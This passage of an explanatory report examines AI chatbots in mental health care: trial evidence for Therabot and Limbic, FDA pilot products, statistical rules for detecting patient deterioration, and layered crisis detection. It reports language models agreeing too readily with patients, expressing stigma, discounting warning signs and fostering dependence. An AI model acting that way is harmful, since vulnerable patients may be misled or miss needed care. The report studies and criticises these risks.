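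A general language model with instructions would handle that reply easily. The developer tells the model to follow CBT, ask questions rather than lecture, and avoid medical advice. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, testing a system called LLM4CBT on real conversation data. But nothing enforces these instructions. The same model interprets them, chooses the exercise and writes the reply, so one misjudgement can affect all three.

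The layered design adds separate checks but restricts what the language model can do, so a better language model will not automatically make a better therapist. The layer also makes the product more predictable when a supplier withdraws a model and the company has to switch. Limbic tested its layer with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models varied in quality on their own, but their results were similar with the layer.

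Scripted chatbots, the oldest design, have the strongest evidence. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* pooled trials of scripted and language-model chatbots and found a modest benefit for depression from the scripted ones. The language-model studies were too small to give robust evidence either way. A service that buys a language-model chatbot because "chatbots work" is therefore relying partly on trials of scripted ones.

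### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a language-model therapist tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College and trained on purpose-made material based on good practice in psychotherapy and CBT. The trial, reported by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers put each person in one of three groups (major depression, generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder) and then randomised them to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts and could also start conversations themselves.

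Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list for all three conditions. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns. A 51% fall would take Denise's score from 14 to about 7, below the threshold for a clinical case.

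These percentages make the treatment look more effective than the trial can show, because they compare users with their own starting scores. Some users would have improved anyway, since people often sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and many then return towards their normal level. The treatment's effect is how much more the users improved than the waiting group.

The participants had also answered an advertisement, rather than being assessed by a service and placed in a low-risk tier. People who volunteer to try a chatbot probably like the idea more than the average patient does.

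Therabot's developers do not recommend using it without clinician oversight, and warned that unsupervised generative AI could become dangerous for users in a crisis. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said, "Patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back", according to *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care* in The Brighter Side of News.

### Better than waiting, but as good as a therapist?

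In the same article, Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, called the results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. He noted that users had spent an average of six hours with Therabot, which he equated to eight therapy sessions. But the trial cannot support the comparison because nobody in it saw a therapist.

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list does not show how the chatbot compares with a human therapist. If depression scores fall by 7 points with the chatbot and by 3 on the waiting list, the chatbot was 4 points better than waiting. A therapist treating the same people might have lowered their scores by 7 points or by 10, and the trial's results would be the same. Using a therapist's figure from an older trial does not solve this, since that trial had different patients and a different waiting list. Waiting lists can also make a treatment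 look more effective than it is, because people on them know they are getting nothing, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot soon.

To show that a chatbot is about as good as a therapist, researchers have to randomise patients between the two. They also have to decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot could be and still be acceptable, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller than that. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

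n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, Δ is the largest acceptable shortfall, and the two constants correspond to a 95% confidence interval and a 90% chance of success if the treatments really are equal. With a standard deviation of 6 points on the PHQ-9 and an acceptable shortfall of 2, the trial needs 189 people in each group, all with depression. Therabot's 210 participants had three different conditions between them.

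Services already give workbooks to people in low-intensity care, so a workbook is a more useful comparison than a waiting list. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* randomised 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the Limbic Care app or to PDF CBT workbooks for six weeks. People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbooks and for 3.8 times as long, but overall, symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups. App users who chose to use its personalised features improved more in anxiety and wellbeing, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

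The usual argument for chatbots is that people will get better because they keep using them. People did keep using this one, which makes the result disappointing. The app may still be worth having if it reaches people who would never use a workbook, but the trial did not test that.

### What the trials show together, and for how long

Reviews that pool the trials usually find that chatbots help with depression. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* combined 27 trials with 4,247 participants and found the largest effect size, 0.55, meaning that the chatbot groups finished 0.55 standard deviations better off than the control groups. With a standard deviation of 6, that is about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot user would finish with a lower score than a randomly chosen control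 about 65% of the time.

Other reviews are less favourable:

| Pooled trials | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for depression, 8 for anxiety | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| 11 for depression | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | not pooled |
| 18 for either | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.34) | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29) |

Positive numbers favour the chatbot, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The first row comes from *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, the second from *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, and the third from an earlier review summarised in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*. On these figures, chatbots probably have a small to moderate benefit for depression. For anxiety, the benefit is small at best and may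 be zero.

The trials' results varied enough that a good average does not guarantee that a particular chatbot will work for a particular group of patients. In the 27-trial review, the likely range for the true effect in a new setting ran from a large benefit (1.23) to a slight harm (0.13).

The 18-trial review described the effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy. But no control group received a course with a therapist, unless one of the two "treatment as usual" groups did. Seven trials used a waiting list or no treatment as the control, and most of the others used books or information. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* reports that in direct comparisons, some AI tools have matched traditional CBT over about two months, but that others have not and few studies include patients with severe problems.

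Little is known about whether the benefits last. Of the 18 trials, 16 lasted two to sixteen weeks with no later follow-up listed, and the other two followed people up at three months. The 27-trial review rated the certainty of its long-term evidence as low for depression and very low for anxiety. Since depression often returns, a service that discharges people when their chatbot course ends cannot assume they will stay well.

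### Limbic's study of its own system

In March 2026, *Nature Medicine* published Limbic's study of its cognitive layer. The study includes a randomised experiment and an analysis of ordinary users' records, and the experiment provides much stronger evidence.

In the experiment, 227 adults with concerns such as low mood or worry each had one live session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model on its own, or the same model with Limbic's layer, assigned at random. None of the participants reported being at risk of harming themselves. Then 22 clinicians trained in CBT read the transcripts, without knowing who or what had conducted each session, and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists.

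Sessions with the layer averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for the models alone, and scored higher than the therapists' sessions. According to Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, 74.3% of sessions with the layer scored above the mark reached by only the top tenth of therapists' sessions. Participants themselves did not rate the AI and the therapists differently.

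Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists* explains that there were only six human therapists and that they worked entirely by text. Therapists normally rely on tone of voice and facial expression, and few train to do therapy by typing, whereas language models are at their best in text. Sessions also score higher on the scale when they follow CBT closely, and Limbic built its layer from a CBT manual. The experiment is good evidence that a language model produces more competent written CBT with the layer than without it. It did not measure whether anyone recovered, which would take a full course of treatment.

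The recovery figures come from the other analysis, which covered 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users in the United States and Britain. Among the users with the most exposure to the layer, 51.7% recovered, against 32.8% of those with less. The users were not randomised, so those who were already getting better may have stayed longer and done more of the exercises, while those who were getting worse may have given up.

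A difference of that size could appear even if the layer did nothing. Suppose some users have a 60% chance of recovering and the rest have a 25% chance, whatever software they use. If the users with the better chance made up three quarters of the high-exposure group and one quarter of the low-exposure group, about 51% of the first group and 34% of the second would recover. The real users may not divide like this, but the published comparison cannot rule it out.

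Limbic's own researchers led the work, as the newsletter Therapist Brief, written for therapists, noted when it called the findings "Promising, Not Proven". Random allocation and blinded ratings protect against some kinds of bias, but the researchers could still have chosen a comparison that made the AI look better. An independent trial with therapists working in their usual way would therefore be very useful.

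### Unpacked, an AI therapist on the telephone

Limbic began treating patients without waiting for such a trial. On 27 August 2026 it started rolling out Unpacked, a service for people with depression or anxiety who have Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. An AI voice agent delivers CBT in scheduled 20-minute telephone calls, and patients can also ring to check in at any hour. People without a smartphone or reliable internet can take part by landline, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees*. Unpacked runs under a pilot in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American devices regulator, lets selected companies offer products before it has authorised them.

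The AI treats patients under the supervision of licensed clinicians employed by Limbic's own medical group. They review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take it over. According to Limbic's launch announcement, a clinician "remains responsible for every patient". How closely clinicians can supervise depends on their caseloads. If one clinician had 300 patients who each had one 20-minute call a week, the calls would total 100 hours a week, and the clinician could review only summaries or samples.

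According to Innolitics, Unpacked excludes people with suicidal ideation, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and people over 80 who show signs of frailty. MedTech Dive reports that patients must speak English and that the service is unsuitable for people with several conditions, which it does not name. Limbic's launch announcement and its page for referring organisations do not list these exclusions, although a family doctor would need them to decide whether to refer someone.

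These exclusions make the service safer, but they will miss patients like Ruth, who hide suicidal thoughts, and patients who first develop such thoughts in the fourth week of treatment.

Limbic's experiment used typed sessions with volunteers, while Unpacked treats mostly older people by voice over a whole course of treatment. Limbic reports that patients feel a stronger bond with the agent when they use voice instead of text, which is encouraging, but a stronger bond does not guarantee a better recovery. Unpacked is still too new to have shown whether its patients get well and stay well.

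Medicare pays Limbic only when patients measurably improve, as the company explains in *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*, its page for groups of doctors and hospitals. Limbic offers to search those groups' insurance claims for the patients who would benefit most and enrol them, with their physician's approval and a chance to opt out. Payment by results gives the company a reason to care about outcomes, but also a reason to prefer people who are likely to improve whatever treatment they get. A high improvement rate will therefore need a fair comparison group before it is strong evidence that the care works.

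### When the AI manages medicines

The same FDA pilot includes products for physical conditions, and these show how much an AI-managed tier could vary. Dexcom's programme combines continuous glucose readings with AI-generated insights to help people improve their blood sugar. Cadence's HypertensionOS goes further by dealing with prescription drugs for adults with stage 2 hypertension, the more serious range of high blood pressure. According to Innolitics, neither company has published much about the studies behind its product, so there are no good trial figures to compare with Therabot's.

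Sources differ on how autonomous HypertensionOS is. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes it as a tool that helps doctors and specialist nurses adjust medication, and Cadence (2026) calls this "clinician-supervised". RAPS (2026), a professional body for regulatory staff, relayed a news report that the tool manages patients autonomously. For a patient, the difference is whether a clinician approves a dose change beforehand or finds out about it afterwards.

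In some ways, blood pressure treatment is better suited to automation than depression treatment. The system takes readings at home, compares the average with a target, checks for side effects and blood test results, proposes a small change in dose, and measures again. The result is a number that does not depend on how the patient feels about the software. But a wrong dose can't be corrected in the next message the way a badly worded sentence from Denise's chatbot can. Too much medication can make an older person faint and break a hip, and some blood pressure drugs can affect the kidneys without the patient noticing. Autonomous prescribing therefore needs limits on the size of each change, blood tests at the right times, and a clinician with the authority to stop it.

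Autonomous prescribing in psychiatry may be easier to start with renewals, because renewing a drug that already suits a patient is less risky than choosing a new one. Legion Health, a virtual clinic, planned a 2026 pilot in Utah in which AI would renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). But a renewal appointment may be the only time in months that a clinician asks the patient how they are, so if software takes over renewals, there has to be another way to check that the patient is still stable.

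### How the treatment itself can do harm

Even when there is no emergency, a therapist can harm a patient by agreeing too readily. CBT requires the therapist to question a patient's thoughts tactfully, and a language model that tends to agree with users may not do so. If Denise writes that she is a useless mother, a reply that sympathises with how hard it must be to fail her son sounds kind but confirms her fear. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) draws criteria for good therapy from the guides that major medical institutions use, and reports that language models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and gave inappropriate responses. Newer models may do better than those available in early 2025, but a service would need to test the version it uses.

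The opposite mistake is to treat a true belief as a distorted one. Suppose Denise writes that her partner will be furious if she spends any money. In a thought record, she would look for evidence that she is exaggerating, but she isn't, because he controls her money and frightens the children. The exercise could teach her to doubt an accurate sense of danger even if every sentence in it was good CBT and passed a check for harmful wording. A practitioner might have asked what happens when he gets angry.

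Dependence is harder to spot because it looks like success in the service's figures, where a dependent patient counts as an engaged one. *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that at an advisory meeting in November 2025, the FDA listed unhealthy attachments to AI among the risks of these products, along with missed suicidal thoughts and misread symptoms. Anxious people often seek reassurance, which calms them briefly but keeps the anxiety going. A chatbot can supply that reassurance every night, whereas a human therapist is unavailable at 2 a.m. and will eventually point out the pattern.

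Other patients drop out, as nearly a third did in the trial of stratified care, even though human practitioners were treating them. When a patient stops opening an app, they may have recovered, lost interest or become too depressed to continue. The usage data look the same in each case, so someone has to contact the patient to find out.

The last harm is delay, and how much it matters depends on what care the patient would otherwise have had. FDA advisers considered a hypothetical patient with major depression who kept refusing therapy but was willing to try software. Her alternative is no treatment, so even a mediocre chatbot may be better. But Owen could spend six weeks using a chatbot that does not help him and then have to wait for a therapist.

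These delays may fall mostly on people who already get less care. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes a risk of a two-tier system in which disadvantaged patients get only AI while better-off patients still see people. It also notes that older people, people on low incomes and ethnic minorities tend to trust and use digital tools less. A service could reduce this risk by letting patients choose a human practitioner at the start, rather than only after the software has failed to help them.

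## How gradual deterioration is detected

If the chatbot isn't helping Owen, his service should find out well before six weeks have passed. Its main evidence will be his weekly questionnaires, which are hard to interpret because scores go up and down even when a patient's condition stays the same. The PHQ-9 is also slow to show changes because it asks about the previous two weeks. When Owen fills it in every week, each questionnaire covers part of the same period as the last, so a bad week only partly shows up at first.

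A course of treatment leaves little time to detect gradual deterioration. The average course in England is 8.6 sessions, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). A rule that needs four scores before it can raise an alarm takes up nearly half the average course.

### Is the change bigger than the noise?

The standard test is the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax devised. It divides the difference between two scores by the standard error of that difference:

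RCI = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff, where S_diff = SD × √2 × √(1 − r).

Here x₁ is the earlier score and x₂ the later one. SD is the standard deviation of scores among comparable patients before treatment, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, or how closely people's scores agree when they fill it in twice without having changed. The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, measurement error alone would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time.

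*Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* used the reliable change index to find people who got worse during unsupervised online therapy, and took the reliability of the PHQ-9 as 0.84. PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 among the NHS patients in *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, a 2018 trial by Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues. These two figures give a standard error of the difference of 3.5 points, so a patient's score has to change by at least 6.9 points to pass the test.

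NHS England's threshold is slightly lower, at 6 points. (On the GAD-7 it is 4, compared with 5 in the 2018 trial.) Based on the figures above, a patient whose depression had not changed would show a rise of 6 or more about 4% of the time.

The threshold depends on whose scores go into the formula. *Supported Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Programs for Depression, Anxiety, and Stress*, a study of university students, reports a threshold of 5.38 for the PHQ-9, while *A Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Internet-Delivered Intervention for Depressive Symptoms* reports 3.97. A patient whose PHQ-9 score rises from 11 to 15 has reliably deteriorated by the second threshold, but not by the first or NHS England's.

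*The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* explains that researchers developed the reliable change index to compare one score from before treatment with one from after it. A service that applies the index every week makes eight comparisons with the first score by the ninth questionnaire. If each comparison has a 4% chance of a false alarm, up to 30% of stable patients would trigger at least one. The true figure would be lower because all eight comparisons share the same first score.

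The service also has to choose which earlier score to compare with. Denise's latest score is 6 points above her first, which only just counts as deterioration, but 9 points above her best (lowest) score. Comparing with the best score so far would detect her relapse sooner but raise more false alarms, since anyone's lowest score is partly luck. In a thesis on NHS talking therapy patients, Thorpe looked for sudden deterioration, defined as a reliable change on the PHQ-9 from one session to the next. This definition suits patients who get much worse within a week, but it misses steady decline.

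### Comparing Owen with similar patients

Suppose Owen's first four weekly scores are 11, 13, 15 and 17. His score rises by 2 points each week, so a rule that requires a larger rise between sessions never fires. A rule that requires a rise of at least six points from the first score fires only at the fourth.

Expected-trajectory methods instead test whether Owen is doing worse than similar patients did at the same stage. The service fits a growth curve to the records of past patients who started with the same score, which gives their average path and how widely they spread around it. From this it calculates a range that should contain 80% of such patients' scores at each session. A patient whose score is above the range is "not on track".

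An 80% range leaves 10% of patients above it, so if scores follow a bell curve, the upper boundary is the average plus 1.28 standard deviations. The expected scores and standard deviations below are invented.

| Week | Owen's score | Rise since week 1 | Expected score (SD) | Upper boundary | Which rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 10.0 (3.0) | 13.8 | Neither |
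| 3 | 15 | 4 | 9.5 (3.5) | 14.0 | Trajectory |
| 4 | 17 | 6 | 9.0 (4.0) | 14.1 | Both |

The trajectory rule detects deterioration a week earlier but raises more false alarms. By week 3 Owen's score has risen by 4 points, and measurement error alone would produce a rise that large in about one stable patient in eight. The service could detect deterioration another week earlier by narrowing the range to 60%, which would lower the week 2 boundary to 12.5. But it would then flag a fifth of all comparable patients in that week alone.

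A trajectory rule can also flag a patient whose score hasn't risen. If he stays at 20 while similar patients fall to 12, he may end up above the boundary. This is useful in stepped care, where failing to improve is also a reason to move to more intensive treatment.

The method depends on a fair comparison with past patients. If their records come from services with human practitioners, the curve shows how patients do with human help, which is probably the right standard for a chatbot. A service might prefer to use its own AI-treated patients because they resemble Owen more closely. But if the chatbot works badly, many of those patients will have done badly too, which will raise the boundary, and Owen could be classed as on track even if he is heading for a poor result.

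### What alerts achieved in NHS services

Delgadillo and colleagues tested expected-trajectory alerts in eight NHS trusts. They randomised 77 therapists, 23 of whom delivered low-intensity treatment, and followed their 2,233 patients. Every therapist could see a graph of each patient's scores. In the feedback group, the graph also showed the expected range, and a red signal appeared when a patient's depression or anxiety score went above it. These therapists had a day's training and were supposed to discuss each signal with the patient, work out what was getting in the way of improvement, and give the case priority in supervision.

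The alerts made no clear difference across all patients. Among the 1,288 patients who were not on track, those in the feedback group finished with less severe symptoms, scoring roughly a point lower on the PHQ-9 after adjustment. The effect sizes were 0.23 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Of these patients, 6.5% in the feedback group reliably deteriorated, compared with 11.1% of the controls. If the alerts caused the whole difference, they prevented one deterioration for about every 22 patients flagged. That benefit is small but worthwhile, since the alerts required only a day's training and some software. The patient's therapist mattered more, accounting for about 11% of the variation in outcomes.

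The control group shows how accurate the flags were, because the researchers classified those patients the same way but their therapists saw no alerts.

| Control group | Reliably deteriorated | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on track | 68 | 542 | 610 |
| On track | 8 | 439 | 447 |
| Total | 76 | 981 | 1,057 |

The sensitivity was 89%, the specificity 45% and the positive predictive value 11%. More than half of the flagged patients in this group later improved reliably without any alert. The 89% makes the method look better than it is, since a patient who finishes treatment 6 points worse has almost certainly crossed the boundary by then. The figure also does not measure how many weeks' warning a therapist would have had.

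These figures suggest a heavy workload for an AI-managed tier. At the same rates, a tier with 1,000 patients would have 577 flagged, and spending twenty minutes on each would take 192 hours. Patients in a low-intensity tier may do better than this mixed group, but a service should check that before deciding how many clinicians to employ.

The alerts in the trial also went to a therapist who was already treating the patient, knew the patient's history, and could ask about the rise at the start of the next session. In an AI-managed tier, the alert goes to the software or to a clinician who may never have spoken to the patient, and the trial did not test whether alerts help in that case. Its therapists were volunteers. The researchers had no record of how often the therapists discussed the signals, and they did not follow the patients after treatment ended.

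### An AI agent that reads the readings

Remote monitoring in physical medicine more often produces too many readings than too few. In Tele-HF, a trial of daily telephone monitoring for heart failure, the average patient set off 35 alerts requiring contact in six months, and the monitoring did not reduce readmissions or deaths. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) blame this kind of overload for several failed trials and propose having an AI agent sort the alerts.

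Sentinel, an AI agent belonging to the American remote monitoring company AnsibleHealth, runs on a general language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of its 21 tools, 17 retrieve patient data such as diagnoses, medicines, past readings, hospital stays, clinical notes and records of calls, one looks up diagnostic codes, and three handle files and searches. For each reading, the agent chooses what to look up and then assigns one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. It made about ten tool calls and cost $0.34 per reading.

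A weight reading has to be interpreted alongside the patient's history. In one case, most of the clinicians who reviewed a reading of 72 kg thought it was not an issue. The agent found that the patient was 87, had left hospital the day before and had gained several kilograms in about two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. It rated the reading urgent, and two doctors who later reviewed the case thought it was at least that serious.

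The test used 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight, taken from 340 patients on one weekday. Three clinicians from a panel of six graded each reading, and their majority grade became the reference standard. Kim and colleagues excluded the readings on which all three disagreed, which left 467. They also tried two simpler systems, one with fixed cut-offs and one that compared each reading with the patient's own last 30 days. "Actionable" in this table means urgent or emergency.

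| | Sentinel | Fixed cut-offs | Patient's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable readings caught (of 104) | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| False alarms (of 363 others) | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 41% | 46% |

Sentinel missed 12 actionable readings but produced about a third as many false alarms as the fixed cut-offs. It correctly identified 23 of the 24 emergencies, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 99%. It rated 105 of the 467 readings as more serious than the clinicians did (over-triage) and 38 as less serious (under-triage). A majority of the clinicians agreed with only 41% of its emergency ratings.

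To compare the agent with individual clinicians, the researchers judged each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading. The clinicians caught 60% of emergencies overall, and the agent caught 97.5%. One nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 actionable readings and the agent caught 19 of the same 21, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the agent beat every clinician at catching them. That nurse practitioner recognised only one emergency in eight, so the agent still performed better overall.

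It is hard to judge how much better the agent was, because there was no firm right answer. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings. They also worked from prepared summaries and typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on each, which is probably not how they would treat a worrying patient. Two doctors reviewed the 17 worst cases of over-triage and largely sided with the agent, but they could see its reasoning while they decided. Nobody reviewed the cases of under-triage in the same way. AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and all six clinicians on the panel co-wrote the paper.

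The study was also retrospective. The agent graded old readings, and its grades didn't affect anyone's treatment, so the results don't show whether using it would have kept patients healthier. Sentinel is promising as a filter for alerts. An agent that could look up Owen's missed sessions and past scores might also filter his alerts well, but that would need a separate test.

### What phones and watches could add

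Passive sensing uses phones and wearable devices, which can record sleep, movement and time away from home without the patient answering questions. This would add daily readings to Owen's eight or nine questionnaire scores, and the readings would continue if he stopped filling in the questionnaires.

These readings are much weaker evidence of depression than a blood pressure reading is of blood pressure. Owen may appear to be moving less because he is depressed, has flu or left his phone on the kitchen table. Denise works late shifts, so a rule that treated irregular sleep as a warning sign would constantly flag her.

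The adaptive system in the Sentinel study compared each patient with their own normal pattern and caught only 19 of 104 actionable readings. It treated values that had been abnormal for weeks as normal for that patient. Denise had felt low for three months before she applied, so her baseline would be the sleep and activity of a depressed person.

Daily checks also produce more false alarms. If a rule wrongly flags a stable patient on 1% of days, and the errors are independent, 43% of stable patients will get at least one false alarm in eight weeks. Sentinel's results don't show whether sensors can reliably detect worsening depression, because they cover only physical readings. Until trials show that sensors can, a change in sleep or movement is better used as a reason to ask the patient how they are than as evidence of deterioration.

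### When the patient stops answering

Every method described so far needs a score, and patients who are getting worse may be the least likely to provide one. NHS England lists distress as one reason for missing scores, along with language or reading difficulties and finding the forms a burden.

Researchers often handle missing scores in ways that would be dangerous in a live service. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted people who did not answer as unchanged. One of the 26 people (4%) in its treatment group had reliably deteriorated on the depression measure, but six had not completed the final questionnaire. If all six had deteriorated too, the figure would have been 27%.

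A more sophisticated approach estimates the missing scores from the patient's other data. *The acceptability, adherence, and preliminary effectiveness of a digital treatment for adolescents* did this, assuming that scores were "missing at random", meaning that data already collected could explain who failed to answer. If Owen's last score was 13 and he stops answering because he has since worsened to 19, the assumption is false, and an estimate based on his earlier scores will probably be too low.

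In a live service, a missed questionnaire can itself be a sign of deterioration. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of patients are deteriorating, and that 40% of them skip the questionnaire in a given week, compared with 15% of everyone else. A patient who skips a week then has a 23% chance of being among those deteriorating (0.04 out of 0.175), more than double the original 10%. If a second missed week were independent of the first, the chance would rise to 44%. It wouldn't be fully independent, because some people skip every week out of habit, so a missed form from someone who always answers should count for more.

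Software can easily be built to treat patients with too little data as if they were fine. The adaptive system in the Sentinel study needed at least ten earlier readings within 30 days, and it classed anything with a shorter history as "not an issue". A service that applied this rule to a weekly PHQ-9 would never flag anyone, because it would have only four or five scores in 30 days. "Not enough data" needs to be a separate category, and someone has to follow up the patients in it.

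Patients may also answer the questionnaire and then miss the session. NHS England expects services to have a system for acting on any deterioration in scores that patients send in remotely, even if they don't attend. An AI-managed tier may have no appointments, so that system has to run all the time.

### When the scores look fine

Slow drift can stay below an alert threshold for months. Suppose a patient's weekly scores are 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14. She has gone from below the clinical threshold to well above it, but a rule that requires a six-point rise would not flag her. A straight line fitted to all eight scores rises by 0.68 points a week with a standard error of 0.38, a ratio of 1.8, whereas comparing only the first and last scores gives a ratio of 1.4. Neither ratio reaches 1.96, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, but 1.8 is enough to justify asking her about the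 change. Drift is easiest to miss when the service keeps updating the baseline, so it should also compare later scores with the patient's first.

A total score can also fall while the problem gets worse. NHS England gives the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who has fewer intrusive memories because she has started avoiding everything that reminds her of the trauma. The answers to individual questions would show this, but the total might not. The GAD-7 also has no questions about compulsions or panic attacks, so a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder could get much worse with hardly any change in score. NHS England therefore recommends adding a questionnaire for the patient's specific disorder.

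The maximum PHQ-9 score is 27, so a score that starts at 22 or above cannot rise by 6 points. Few people in a low-intensity tier should start that high, but some may.

Patients can also exaggerate or play down their symptoms in their weekly answers to get or avoid a human clinician, just as they can at intake. The reliable change formula doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that errors are random. NHS England wants patients' feedback questionnaires to be confidential so that people answer honestly, but the service has to see symptom scores to act on them. The best check may be to compare the scores with other evidence. If Owen reports sleeping well but messages the chatbot at 4 a.m. most nights, someone should ask him about it. It would also help to tell patients that they can keep using the chatbot even if their scores rise.

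A questionnaire may work less well in translation, or for people who describe distress in different terms from those on the form. If the PHQ-9's reliability in some language were 0.70 instead of 0.84, with the same standard deviation, the standard error of the difference would rise from 3.5 to 4.8 points. A six-point rule would then wrongly flag about 11% of stable patients at each comparison, instead of 4%. If a translation made people understate their symptoms, the service would miss patients who were getting worse. Services can look for this by having practitioners assess a sample of patients in each language group, including some with steady scores, and comparing the scores with what the patients tell them.

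## How acute danger is detected in conversation

Four days before her next questionnaire, Denise types to the chatbot that her family would be better off without her. A service can check each message with fixed triggers, then a trained classifier, then a language model that reads the whole conversation. It can then ask the patient a follow-up question and assign an urgency level that determines how quickly a human responds.

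### One message through the chain

Fixed triggers are words, symptoms or readings that people have listed in advance. A match sends the case to a human regardless of a language model's assessment. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a system that answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. Its router classifies each message as life-threatening, routine, administrative or invalid. Chest pain, severe bleeding, a severe allergic reaction and suicidal thoughts count as life-threatening. The router sends these messages straight to a clinician, bypassing the part of the system that writes replies.

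A trigger catches only what its designers anticipated. *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues) gives the example of a filter that flags the word "kill" in a harmless sentence but misses a subtler expression of hopelessness. Denise's message contains no word that would be on a typical keyword list. Guan and colleagues had a language model grade Healink's answers to 400 real questions and had doctors grade a set of 85, but good answers are not evidence that the router catches every emergency.

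To prevent invented answers and breaches of privacy, Healink also ends a query if the symptoms don't fit the patient's recorded diagnosis, or if the question is about someone else. But a symptom that doesn't fit the diagnosis may be the first sign of a new illness, and a message about someone else may disclose abuse. Passing such queries to a person would be safer.

A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score each new message for danger. It can flag Denise's message even though no single word in it is alarming, because people in danger have written similar sentences before. Limbic's screen for suicidal thoughts is one such classifier. But a classifier that reads one message at a time has little context, and dangerous messages are rare. If 40 of the 40,000 messages a service receives in a week signal acute danger, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity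 will catch 36 of them but also flag about 400 harmless ones. The text may also lack the information needed to make some distinctions. Bolpagni and colleagues point out that self-harm and a suicide attempt differ in the person's intention, which people often leave unstated.

A language model can read the whole conversation along with the questionnaire scores. It could connect Denise's message with her earlier remark about being a useless mother and with the rise in her PHQ-9 score to 20. This makes it the best automatic check for danger expressed indirectly, but also the least predictable, because it can detect a warning sign and then give a reason to discount it.

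Denise might mean that she is exhausted, or that she is thinking of ending her life. A clinician would ask her whether she is thinking of suicide, and the software can too. Her answer would be better evidence than any inference from the first message. But Ruth, who hides her suicidal thoughts, would probably answer no, and Denise might close the app without replying. A "no" should therefore lower the urgency of an alert without cancelling it, and if a patient doesn't reply, the alert should stand.

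The urgency level turns all this into an instruction, such as "contact her now" or "contact her within 24 hours". It sets how soon someone should respond to what the patient has just written, whereas the low, medium and high risk categories that NHS England rejects predict what she will do later. If the level stays in her record as a label, it no longer differs from those categories.

How a service combines the checks matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose the triggers miss 50% of dangerous messages, the classifier 20% and the language model 10%, and their mistakes are independent. If a flag from any one check is enough to raise an alarm, the service misses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous messages. If all three must flag a message, it catches only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36%. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because indirect wording makes detection harder for all three,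 so the first design would miss more than 1%.

### What the system should look for

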